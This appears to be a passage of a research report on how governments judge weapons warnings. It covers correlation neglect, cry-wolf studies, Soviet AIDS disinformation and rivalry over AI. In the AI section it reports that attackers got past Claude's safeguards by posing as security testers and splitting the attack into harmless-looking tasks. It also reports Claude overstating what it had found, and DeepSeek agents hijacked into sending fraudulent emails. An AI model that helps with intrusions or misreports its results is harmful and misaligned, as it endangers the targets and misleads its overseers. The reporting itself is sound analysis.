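A government that counts repetitions as independent reports will believe a warning too readily. If three sources, each with a 40 per cent false-alarm rate, investigated independently and gave the same warning, each would double the odds, raising belief to about 30 per cent. Five such sources would raise it to 63 per cent. But if four of the five had copied the fifth, belief should stay at 10 per cent, the level justified by one report. The KGB's AIDS story gained credibility as newspapers quoted one another.

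Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites several empirical studies that found it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of research on how people learn from each other, describes one model in which each person wrongly assumes that everyone who spoke earlier relied only on private information. Later speakers then give far too much weight to the earliest opinions, and the whole group can become very confident of something false. The same reasoning applies to denials. If five allied governments reject a charge after reading the same briefing, the last four rejections add little to the first.

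### Who gains when nobody believes such warnings?

The worked example helps show how much a state with a secret weapons programme gains when people distrust such warnings in general. Suppose a reliable source, with a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, accuses that state. Listeners who judged the source on its merits would be 68 per cent confident that the charge was true. If they have come to assume that propaganda gives all such charges a 40 per cent false-alarm rate, they will be only 10 per cent confident. If other countries need to be at least 50 per cent confident before they impose sanctions, the guilty state escapes them without disproving anything.

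This resembles the liar's dividend, the advantage a guilty party gains by calling true evidence fake when people know that fakes are common. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), on evidence before international criminal courts, gives the example of a commander who sees a video of himself giving an unlawful order and replies that someone cloned his voice. The reply can help him even if the judges eventually reject it.

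*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) warns that even a detected influence campaign can make people suspicious of authentic sources. It cites survey experiments in which people who had learned about deepfakes were more likely to think that real videos were fake. *Lawful but Awful* (2025) suggests that large amounts of false material could also lead people to stop believing anything. The experiments concerned videos, so they only suggest what might happen to weapons warnings.

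A state that makes false charges to spread distrust also makes its own future warnings harder to believe. That matters little to a government that expects to be accused more often than it accuses others.

Distrust alone doesn't protect a guilty state from inspection. Even if listeners think a warning has only a 10 per cent chance of being true, a check that costs one-fiftieth of the loss is well worth making. The state therefore also has a reason to make checking expensive, for example by keeping inspectors out or moving equipment between sites. If a check costs a fifth of the loss, it is worth making only when the chance is above 20 per cent. Listeners at 68 per cent would still check, but those at 10 per cent would not.

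### Where the models fit governments badly

No government knows a rival's false-alarm rate with any precision. A source that raises false alarms in 14 per cent of situations without danger would still get through twenty of them without a false alarm about one time in twenty, and its next warning would justify only a 23 per cent belief that the danger was real. Few governments have even twenty comparable cases, and it can take years to learn which warnings were false, as with Sverdlovsk, where the truth took more than a decade to establish.

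Intelligence analysts have tried using Bayes' rule. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, points out that analysts already deal in probabilities when they write "very likely" or "possibly", because their evidence is incomplete. But in the CIA's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, analysts who had used the rule on three problems reported many limitations, and found the results least satisfying for the most complex problem, the Middle East. The numbers in the worked example are most useful for finding which assumptions a decision depends on. If checking a warning is worthwhile at every plausible false-alarm rate, the government does not need to decide how honest its rival is.

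Theories of cheap talk and credibility usually treat the speaker as one person who knows the truth, but a government is many people who may be mistaken. A listener who has ruled out lying therefore still has to allow for honest mistakes. Salonen and Wiberg accept that game theory often requires more information than anyone can get and leaves out history and personality. They defend it as a tool for analysis, not a description of how politicians behave.

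The government judging the warning also has its own interests. It may want to believe a charge because it already plans to act against the accused, or reject it because the accused sells it gas. It can then choose a starting estimate that produces the answer it wants.

Accusers can adapt to whatever rule a government uses to decide which charges to check. If a government promised to check every charge with more than a 2 per cent chance of being true, a hostile rival could invent charges about more and more laboratories to keep the government's inspectors busy. Eventually fewer than 2 per cent of the charges would be true, and it would no longer be worth checking them all.

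## Do people stop heeding warnings after false alarms?

False alarms sometimes make people respond less to later warnings. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and it is weaker and less regular than in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Much of the evidence concerns storms, because forecasters issue many warnings and record which ones were wrong, whereas nobody has a comparable record for weapons allegations.

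Weather researchers usually report a false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that turn out to be false. The false-alarm rate is the share of situations without danger in which a warning is issued anyway. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the forecasters' false-alarm rate is tiny because they issue no warning on most days without a tornado. In the earlier worked example, a rival with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent had a false-alarm ratio of 32 per cent, since 19 of its 59 warnings were false.

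### Threats of electric shock

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect in a series of laboratory experiments, which he described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He warned volunteers that they would receive an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. They were less afraid the second time, and he found the effect fairly strong and reliable.

In some versions the volunteers could also act to protect themselves. They heard three warnings over three minutes and could act at any point before the shock. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz suspected that the timing of this decision explained how fear and protective action were related, so in his next experiment he put people under time pressure.

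People can feel less afraid and still act, and a volunteer who has seen one shock cancelled has good reason to expect the next to be cancelled too. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) tested 138 students with alarms of varying reliability. Experiments of this kind suggest that people respond to alarms roughly in proportion to how likely they think the danger is. If so, much of the cry-wolf effect is a reasonable response to an unreliable source.

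### Tornado warnings

Warnings about hazards with a high false-alarm ratio lead to less early action over time, according to the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023). Research on tornadoes has produced more mixed findings.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio, even after accounting for the strength of the tornado and the length of the warning. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. This is only indirect evidence that people ignored warnings, because casualty records do not show what people did when they heard them.

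For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 households within about a month of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, most of which had produced tornadoes, and asked people what they had done. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have protected themselves. The researchers estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher lowers the odds of taking any protective action by about 18 per cent, and the odds of taking shelter, compared with doing nothing, by about 39 per cent.

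These effects are large but hard to explain. Most counties had a false alarm ratio above 50 per cent, yet 65 per cent of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at only 1 or 2 out of 10. Their ratings did not depend on the actual ratio and did not predict what they did. People may learn from false alarms without counting them, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that affects sheltering. The response rate was only 11 per cent, and the sample had too many women and older people.

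In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) did not find that people stopped heeding tornado warnings after false alarms. They surveyed 4,162 people online in twelve south-eastern states in the summer of 2016 and matched the answers to five years of county records. Neither the actual share of warnings that were false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted on a warning. On average, respondents thought 39 per cent of warnings were false alarms, but the true figure for their counties was about 87 per cent.

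Surprisingly, people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. Each additional percentage point in their estimate of the false alarm rate was associated with a little under 1 per cent higher odds of acting. This may be because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take shelter more often.

The disagreement is probably not just a matter of chance, because the margins of error implied by Lim and colleagues' figures rule out an effect as large as the one Trainor and colleagues estimated. But the two teams measured slightly different things. Trainor's team asked about a particular storm a few weeks earlier, while Lim's respondents had to remember a tornado that might have happened years before. About 30 per cent of Lim's respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false, so the survey could show little about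 places with reliable warnings.

Lim's team also asked people how they react to false alarms. About 58 per cent agreed that a false alarm made them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 38 per cent agreed that it made them second-guess future warnings. Respondents mainly felt relief and gratitude after a false alarm, and were no angrier than during the warning itself. These self-reports are weak evidence of what people would do in a storm, but they suggest that many forgive a forecaster who was trying to protect them.

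#### Fewer false alarms, more missed storms

In 2010 the US National Weather Service was already trying to reduce false alarms because it expected them to make people complacent, according to Bushfire CRC's *Crying Wolf*, an Australian article on warning fatigue. After a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011, the service's survey there concluded that frequent sirens had desensitised many residents, and this became a key reason for a new focus on false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that between 2011 and 2015 forecasters reduced the false-alarm ratio from 73 to 70 per cent, but the share of tornadoes they detected fell from 75 to 58 per cent. Some of the missed tornadoes were very weak, but this is still a large drop in detection to accept for the sake of avoiding an effect that researchers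 disagree about. In a 2015 study cited by Lim and colleagues, missed tornadoes also lowered people's trust in the service, as false alarms did.

### An experiment with icy roads

Counties differ in many ways, but an experimenter can vary only the false-alarm ratio. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) did this in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, with students who played the manager of a road maintenance company. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

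On each of 60 winter nights, the students saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salt cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it made sense to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 per cent. Most students also received advice from a computer, which recommended salting once the chance of freezing reached 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the student. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 nights. After LeClerc removed students who had not taken the task seriously, 354 remained.

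| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salt | Share of advice to salt that was a false alarm | Freezing nights without advice to salt | Trust in the forecast (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The compliance score compares how often decisions matched the advice among students who received it and students who did not. A score of 1 means the advice made no difference.

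In an experiment where a computer warned people of freezing nights, people trusted the warnings more when there were fewer false alarms, which is the cry-wolf effect. But the group with the fewest false alarms complied least, perhaps because the computer had failed to warn them of 11 of the 18 freezing nights. A source that warns only when it is nearly certain may therefore lose influence too.

The effect of false alarms was also small over the range that matters most to a forecaster. Among students who received only advice, raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of their decisions. But at the 20 per cent threshold, telling students the chance of freezing along with the advice raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and improved their decisions. It may also have raised trust slightly.

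Even the most reliable version of the computer was wrong more than half the time when it advised salting, so the experiment cannot show how people treat a source that is nearly always right. The students also risked only a small cash prize.

More recent research has mostly found that false alarms have some effect. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) concluded in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* that both false and missed alarms change how people prepare for the season ahead. People who tried a fire-warning phone app for two weeks also trusted it less after false alarms and were less inclined to keep using it.

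### Mistakes and lies

Bushfire CRC points out that modern readers usually see the boy who cried wolf as a liar. But forecasters who raise a false alarm have almost always made an honest mistake, so research on storms provides little evidence of how people treat a source that has lied.

When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning about something that then did not happen. Another 35 per cent described a warning issued without good cause, and a few of these people said that forecasters had lied. The two groups did not differ significantly in whether they protected themselves. The question was about what the term meant, not whether respondents thought their own forecasters were honest.

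A laboratory study suggests that deception damages trust for longer than unfair behaviour alone. In *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006), people played a game in which they could entrust money to a partner who sometimes kept it. Those who lost money came to trust the partner again after a run of fair behaviour, but if the partner had also deceived them, their trust never fully recovered, even after an apology and a promise. The stakes were small and the partners were strangers, but the result supports the view that an invented weapons allegation damages trust more than a mistaken one.

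A false alarm can also make people doubt the reassurance that follows. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly announced that a ballistic missile was on its way, and took 38 minutes to send everyone a correction. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, found that the anxiety people expressed on Twitter rose by 3.4 per cent every 15 minutes during the wait and persisted after officials had tweeted that there was no missile. Some people did not know whether to believe the officials' tweets.

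### AIDS theories and trust in medicine

False allegations can also reduce trust in the accused, and in the case of AIDS this may have led to deaths. For *Are HIV/AIDS Conspiracy Beliefs a Barrier to HIV Prevention Among African Americans?*, Bogart and Thorburn (2005) surveyed 500 black Americans aged 15 to 44 by telephone. Nearly half agreed that HIV was man-made, about 27 per cent that AIDS came from a government laboratory, and 12 per cent that the CIA had created and spread it. Men who held stronger beliefs in such theories used condoms less consistently, even after the researchers adjusted for background and sexual history.

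Other studies found similar links with testing and treatment, but the links depended on which theory people believed. In South Africa, Bogart, Kalichman and Simbayi (2008) found that people who thought AIDS was a genocidal plot were less likely to have had an HIV test. In the United States, Bogart and colleagues (2010) used electronic pill bottles to track whether 214 black men with HIV took their medicine. Men who distrusted the treatment, for example because they thought the government was using patients as guinea pigs, missed more doses. After accounting for this distrust, the study found no clear link between missed doses and believing that HIV was man-made. The Soviet story was about where the virus came from, so it may have done less direct harm than rumours about the drugs.

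None of these surveys can show that the theories caused the behaviour, because someone who already distrusts doctors may both believe the theories and avoid the clinic.

It is even harder to say how much of the belief came from the KGB's campaign, because similar rumours were already circulating in the United States and nobody surveyed people early enough to provide a baseline. In 1990, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, a civil rights organisation, surveyed 1,056 black church members and found that 35 per cent thought AIDS was a form of genocide and another 30 per cent were unsure (Thomas and Quinn 1991). By then, respondents could have heard the theory from neighbours, activists, American television or a newspaper that had got it from Moscow.

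Thomas and Quinn connected the distrust to the Tuskegee study, the US government's study of untreated syphilis in black men. That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Brandon, Isaac and LaVeist (2005) found that black residents of Baltimore distrusted medical care more than white residents did but knew no more about Tuskegee, and that knowing about Tuskegee did not predict distrust. People can distrust doctors because of how doctors have treated them or their families, without knowing about a famous scandal.

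Evidence from South Africa suggests that belief in AIDS conspiracy theories was linked to local politics. Grebe and Nattrass (2012), in *AIDS Conspiracy Beliefs and Unsafe Sex in Cape Town*, analysed a survey of young adults. African men who trusted President Mbeki's health minister more than her successor had about seven times the odds of believing the theories. African women who had never heard of the Treatment Action Campaign, which fought Mbeki's AIDS policy, had three times the odds of believing them. Among African women, those who believed the theories had half the odds of using a condom.

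The KGB probably made the theory better known and gave it a more specific culprit. But the surveys don't show how much of the belief, or how many of the deaths, its campaign caused.

#### What a poll about Ukraine would need to ask

Polls about the Ukrainian laboratories raise a different problem, because much of the story was true. The United States did fund "biolabs" in Ukraine, but Russia charged that it was developing biological weapons there. A question about "US biological laboratories" would group people who know about the funding with people who believe the charge, and could make well-informed people look like victims of propaganda.

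The date of a poll also matters, because an American who answered in March 2022 might have been reacting to the first television reports, while one who answered after June 2026 might have been trusting the US director of national intelligence. To measure the harm done by the charge, a pollster would need to ask separately about the laboratories' existence, funding and purpose, and repeat the same questions to the same people. Even then, belief in the charge alone would not show that Russia had reduced anyone's trust, since someone who already distrusted the US government might believe it for that reason.

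### Do politicians gain by calling true reports fake?

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, that tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling true stories misinformation. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician, such as an offensive remark. Some then read a made-up response in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. The researchers compared their support for the politician with that of participants who saw a different response or none.

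The false denials raised support for the politician among members of the politician's own party, the other party and independents, and they worked better than apologising or staying silent. Support rose both when the denial stressed that nobody could know what was true any more and when it urged supporters to rally against the politician's opponents.

The denials helped when participants had read about the scandal, but mostly failed when they had watched a video of it. Weapons warnings are usually closer to the written version, because the public reads an intelligence summary or an inspectors' report and rarely sees the weapon. Video may also become less effective against denials as people get used to convincing fakes.

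The denials did not reduce participants' trust in the media in general. This is some evidence against the fear that every false claim of fakery makes people doubt everything, but participants saw only one denial, and years of them might have a different effect. Participants were also judging politicians from their own country, and party loyalty could often guide their judgment. A foreign government accused of making nerve gas has no such loyalty among American voters, but it may have it at home or among its allies.

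### Are officials any different?

Experiments on the public may help show how officials respond to warnings, even though officials' training and secret information might make them more careful judges. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Kertzer (2022) gathered 162 comparisons in which researchers had tried the same experiment on political elites and on the public. The two groups usually responded in similar ways, and he concluded that political scientists exaggerate the difference. However, his comparisons covered many kinds of political decisions, and no experiment seems to have given serving officials a series of false alarms from a rival and then a true one.

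Officials can often check whether a warning is true. Wiczorek and Meyer tested how often people looked for more information after a signal from an alarm system. When the risk was high, people with a system prone to false alarms checked more often, both after alarms and when the system was silent. In other laboratory work, people ignored many alarms when at least half were false, but ignored far fewer once they could find out whether an alarm was valid. A government with satellites, spies or access to inspectors may therefore respond to an unreliable accuser by investigating more, which is often the rational response.

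Governments have more reason than households to hesitate after a false alarm, because acting on one can do more harm. A family that shelters from a tornado that never comes loses half an hour, while a government that acts on a false weapons charge may break off relations, impose sanctions or start a war. Governments also take longer to find out whether a warning was true. A household knows by the evening whether the tornado arrived, but governments argued about the cause of the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk for more than a decade.

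The greatest difference from storm warnings is that an enemy can exploit the effect of false alarms. Breznitz called such dangers "cynical", as opposed to "naive" ones such as storms. Egypt appears to have exploited this effect against Israel in 1973 by repeatedly calling up reservists and holding exercises near the Suez Canal. In the spring, Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, put his forces on alert, although the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely. No attack came, and Zeira looked right. In early October Egypt massed its troops again, and Zeira still thought war unlikely. Israel had not fully mobilised when Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

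The spring alert probably made the October warning easier to dismiss, but Israeli intelligence also believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel. Analysts who held that theory might have discounted the troop movements even without the earlier alarm.

Egypt was itself the threat that Israel was trying to detect, whereas a government that invents a weapons charge is usually accusing someone else. Bomb warnings from militant groups are in some ways a closer parallel, because they come from an enemy who might be lying. Police in Northern Ireland and Spain tended to act on such warnings when a group was known to warn only before real attacks and hoax calls from outsiders were rare. But the militants often had a reason to be honest, since killing civilians could lose them the local support they depended on. A government that falsely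 accuses a rival of making germ weapons may gain from being believed.

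## Have warnings about dangerous AI been used or dismissed as weapons between rivals?

Rivals have used warnings about AI to attack each other and have dismissed such warnings as hostile propaganda. These rivals include companies as well as governments, because AI developers compete for customers and disagree about how strictly governments should regulate them. But nobody has publicly documented a government secretly inventing an AI danger and blaming another country for it, as the KGB did with AIDS.

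Public arguments often mix up three kinds of claim. The first is that a particular rival's AI is dangerous, or that the rival is using AI to do harm. The second is a general warning that accuses no country. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote in April 2026 that AI posed "an existential risk to the human race", as quoted in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. The third is a countercharge that someone's warning is really a rival's operation. A countercharge is about the speaker, so it and the warning can both be true.

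The Chinese government has answered several accusations about Chinese AI in similar terms. In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, was aiding China's military and intelligence operations. The Defence Ministry called this "slander and smear", according to *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use* (Jiang, 2025). In 2026 American officials accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's commerce ministry responded by accusing the US of "AI hegemonism", according to The Next Web's *China accuses the US of ‘AI hegemonism’ and threatens countermeasures*. In September the foreign ministry also complained of smears (The Next Web, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

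*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows China's commerce ministry denying that Chinese companies had distilled, or copied, American models while arguing that both countries distil widely. Copying a model is not a weapons hazard, but the same problem applies to denials of weapons charges: if a government issues much the same denial whether or not a charge is true, outsiders can't use the denial to judge the charge.

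### Anthropic's report of AI-run espionage

In November 2025 the American company Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to break into computer networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

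The attackers chose the targets and told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms testing clients' defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and gave them to several copies of Claude. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried out stolen passwords and sorted stolen files by their value to a spy. People approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack and choosing which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

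It also admitted that Claude often exaggerated, claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery. A company that only wanted to advertise its model's power would probably have left this out.

The next day, Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, said he was not familiar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence", and added that China opposed hacking. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), which reprints a New York Times article, notes that Anthropic had not disclosed how it identified the hackers or who the 30 targets were. Lin had a point, because outsiders could not examine Anthropic's reasons for claiming "high confidence" that the group worked for the Chinese state.

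Independent security specialists made a similar complaint. Such reports usually include "indicators of compromise", technical traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own networks, but Anthropic gave none. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasts this with a report that the security company Volexity had published a month earlier about another group it believed was linked to China. Volexity supplied indicators and gave its reasons for thinking the group was using AI, which were the speed and variety of its campaigns and some nonsensical decisions. It also admitted that no single piece of evidence was conclusive. Anthropic could have published similar traces without naming any victims.

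An earlier exaggeration by Anthropic counted, in a small way, against its later warning about espionage. In 2024 its security chief, Jason Clinton, claimed that one of its models could find complex security flaws in software with simple prompts. An outside researcher then pointed out that the model appeared to have made up both the flaw and the fix. The Stack reminded readers of this when it reported the doubts about the espionage case.

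Academics interviewed for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* mostly doubted that the attack was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, thought it looked more like advanced automation directed by humans. Seun Ajao, who teaches data science, found many details plausible but thought Anthropic had probably overstated the AI's role. He said there was cause for concern even if it had.

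#### The charge of regulatory capture

Other critics attacked Anthropic's motives. After Senator Chris Murphy cited the report and called for tougher regulation, Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when a company gets the government to write rules that serve the company. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, the theory is that strict rules would hurt open models, which anyone can download and run, and so help companies like Anthropic that keep their models closed. A month earlier, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" for the same purpose, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

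Anthropic might well benefit from such rules, but that does not show whether anyone used Claude to break into a network. LeCun's employer had released open models and stood to lose from the rules he opposed, so anyone who rejected Anthropic's warning because of its commercial interest would have to reject his criticism too.

A security researcher known as the Grugq asked why Chinese hackers would need an American model if China was doing so well in AI. The question was reasonable, but other Chinese operators have also used an American model. In June 2026, OpenAI caught some of them using its chatbot ChatGPT to write posts criticising American AI, and could not explain why they had not used a Chinese model.

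#### What later evidence supports

Later tests strongly support the claim that AI can carry out most of an attack. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reports results from the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, which used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The most capable American models completed 28.5 steps on average, and two of them have finished the whole attack, one in six out of ten attempts and the other in seven. The network had no active defenders, so real targets would be harder, but Mitrokotsa's view that AI would struggle to chain the stages of a complex attack without human checks now looks dated.

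In September 2026 Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* that the method it described in 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to individuals. The new report also includes sections of indicators, which the earlier one lacked. A company that confirms its own warning adds only a little evidence, but others can check parts of this report. For example, Anthropic described Russian spies who attacked hotel guests through the hotels' wireless networks, and Microsoft had published its own report on the technique in July.

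This is little help in establishing who was behind the 2025 attacks. Anthropic now warns investigators that an operation's sophistication no longer reveals much about who is running it, because AI gives individuals abilities that used to require a state. In the 2026 report, it calls the earlier campaign "suspected state-sponsored", a more cautious description than it first gave. A reader in November 2025 could sensibly have accepted the warning about the method and reserved judgement on whether China was responsible.

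### The American tests of DeepSeek

Outsiders can check claims about DeepSeek's models more easily because the company lets anyone download them. On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results.

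| What CAISI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance |
| Hijacking, in which hidden instructions divert an AI agent from its user's task | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely to obey than leading American models |
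| Jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into answering requests it should refuse | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of malicious requests, American models 8% |
| Misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many |

In simulations, hijacked DeepSeek agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away users' passwords. This would matter a great deal to a company that let such an agent handle its email. But the higher cost and the political slant are ordinary commercial and editorial faults. The slant was also smaller than "four times" suggests. According to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), the slanted narratives appeared in 5 per cent of DeepSeek's answers in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

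Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that CAISI's results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". In its report, however, CAISI called the results preliminary, acknowledged "methodological limitations" and said it was not asserting that any model was superior in general, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. The tests could not support a conclusion about foreign AI in general because every foreign model tested came from one company.

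#### The objection that it was industrial policy

The developer Eric Hartford called the evaluation a political hit piece. He argues in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that it was "industrial policy, not neutral evaluation", designed to protect American companies from a free competitor. Hartford also has a stake in the dispute, since he makes and gives away AI models without built-in restrictions.

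There is good evidence for the motive. Lutnick's statement reads like an advertisement, and President Trump's AI plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI's stated tasks include helping to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Hartford's criticisms of the tests are more mixed.

CAISI presented no evidence of spyware or hidden access in DeepSeek's models, as he says, but NIST's announcement did not claim that they contained either. He also says the evaluation blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's own service, which sends data to China, and running a downloaded copy, which does not. But CAISI tested downloaded copies, as Ticong reports, so its findings on hijacking and jailbreaking also apply to people who never connect to a Chinese server.

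CAISI compared DeepSeek with four American models, one of which, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was open. Hartford is therefore wrong to complain that the comparison included no other open models. But it would have helped to include more, such as Meta's Llama or models from the French company Mistral. Without them, readers could not tell whether DeepSeek was unusually insecure or whether open models in general were easier to misuse.

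He also objects that some of the benchmarks were secret, so nobody could repeat them. That is a real drawback, but developers can train a model on the answers to a public test. Finally, he points out that CAISI looked for Chinese government narratives and not American ones. That is a fair criticism of the political test, but it doesn't affect the security results.

Hartford mostly disputes what the figures mean, not the figures themselves. CAISI could have measured DeepSeek's weaknesses correctly while Lutnick used the measurements to sell American products. (Some federal bodies, including NASA and the US Navy, had already told staff not to use DeepSeek, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*.)

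#### Did later tests favour American companies?

CAISI's later evaluations help in judging its honesty, because some of their results were awkward for the government that published them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) found that DeepSeek's new model cost less than the comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks, which an agency that existed only to promote American products would have had reason to hide. In an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, NIST reported that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models but might resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than other open Chinese models.

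CAISI also fixed its overall set of benchmarks for V4 before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. On those benchmarks, V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked about equal to American models released two months earlier. The choice of tests can therefore change how far behind a model appears by half a year, even when everyone reports the scores honestly.

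The Americans tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with Britain's AI Security Institute. They found that it was much worse at hacking than the best American models, but that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Britain's participation makes deliberate distortion less likely, but it is not fully independent confirmation, because the two countries are allies and their institutes ran the evaluation together. A test by a country with no stake in the rivalry would be more convincing.

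### Accusing the people who warn

Some Americans have accused critics of AI of serving China. The most detailed accusation is in *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), published by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for American leadership in computing infrastructure. The paper opens by describing a panel on "the existential threat of AI" that Sanders held in the US Capitol on 29 April 2026. Two of the four speakers were Chinese: Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who advises China's State Council and chairs a national committee on AI governance, and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue called the idea of a US–China AI race "an inaccurate narrative" and proposed "safe zones" for cooperation.

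The institute calls the panel the culmination of an influence campaign and offers three kinds of evidence. Chinese and Russian state media had published stories attacking American data centres, the large computing sites that AI needs. Neville Roy Singham, an American in Shanghai, had funded activist groups whose views on AI and chip exports matched Beijing's. Foundations tied to wealthy Swiss and British donors had funded organisations that oppose data centres.

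The stories were real, but the state media published them openly under their own names. The Singham network is more serious, because a 2023 New York Times investigation found that its groups coordinated their work without always disclosing their ties. Congressional committees have opened inquiries, but the institute concedes that the US government has not charged any of the groups under its foreign agents law. The foundation money is the weakest evidence, because European donors can support environmental campaigns that might benefit China without working for Beijing.

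The panel cannot explain Sanders's bill to halt new AI data centres, because he introduced it a month earlier. He defended the bill by attacking "Big Tech oligarchs", and in April he listed harms to democracy, privacy and the environment as well as the danger to humanity. None of these concerns needed a Chinese source. (Opponents such as Senator Mark Warner argued that halting construction would give China the lead, which is a separate question from who inspired the bill.)

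Xue's government position is a good reason to treat his policy advice with care, but it does not prove that his concern about AI is insincere. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces China's interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, before high-level policy figures such as Xue joined them in a national association. Jakob Segal also sincerely believed a theory that suited Moscow, and listeners had to examine his virology to learn that it was wrong.

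In June 2026 congressional Republicans called for investigations into whether China and other adversaries were fuelling protests against data centres, according to the OECD's *US Lawmakers Warn of Chinese Influence Campaigns Targeting AI Data Centers* (2026). Sceptics replied that the protests had domestic causes. Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback* cites the China scholar Samm Sacks, who distinguished seeding concerns from exploiting existing ones. It also quotes someone from the American Enterprise Institute, which had criticised Sanders over the panel, warning that telling Americans China had paid for their opinions was "not a winning political message".

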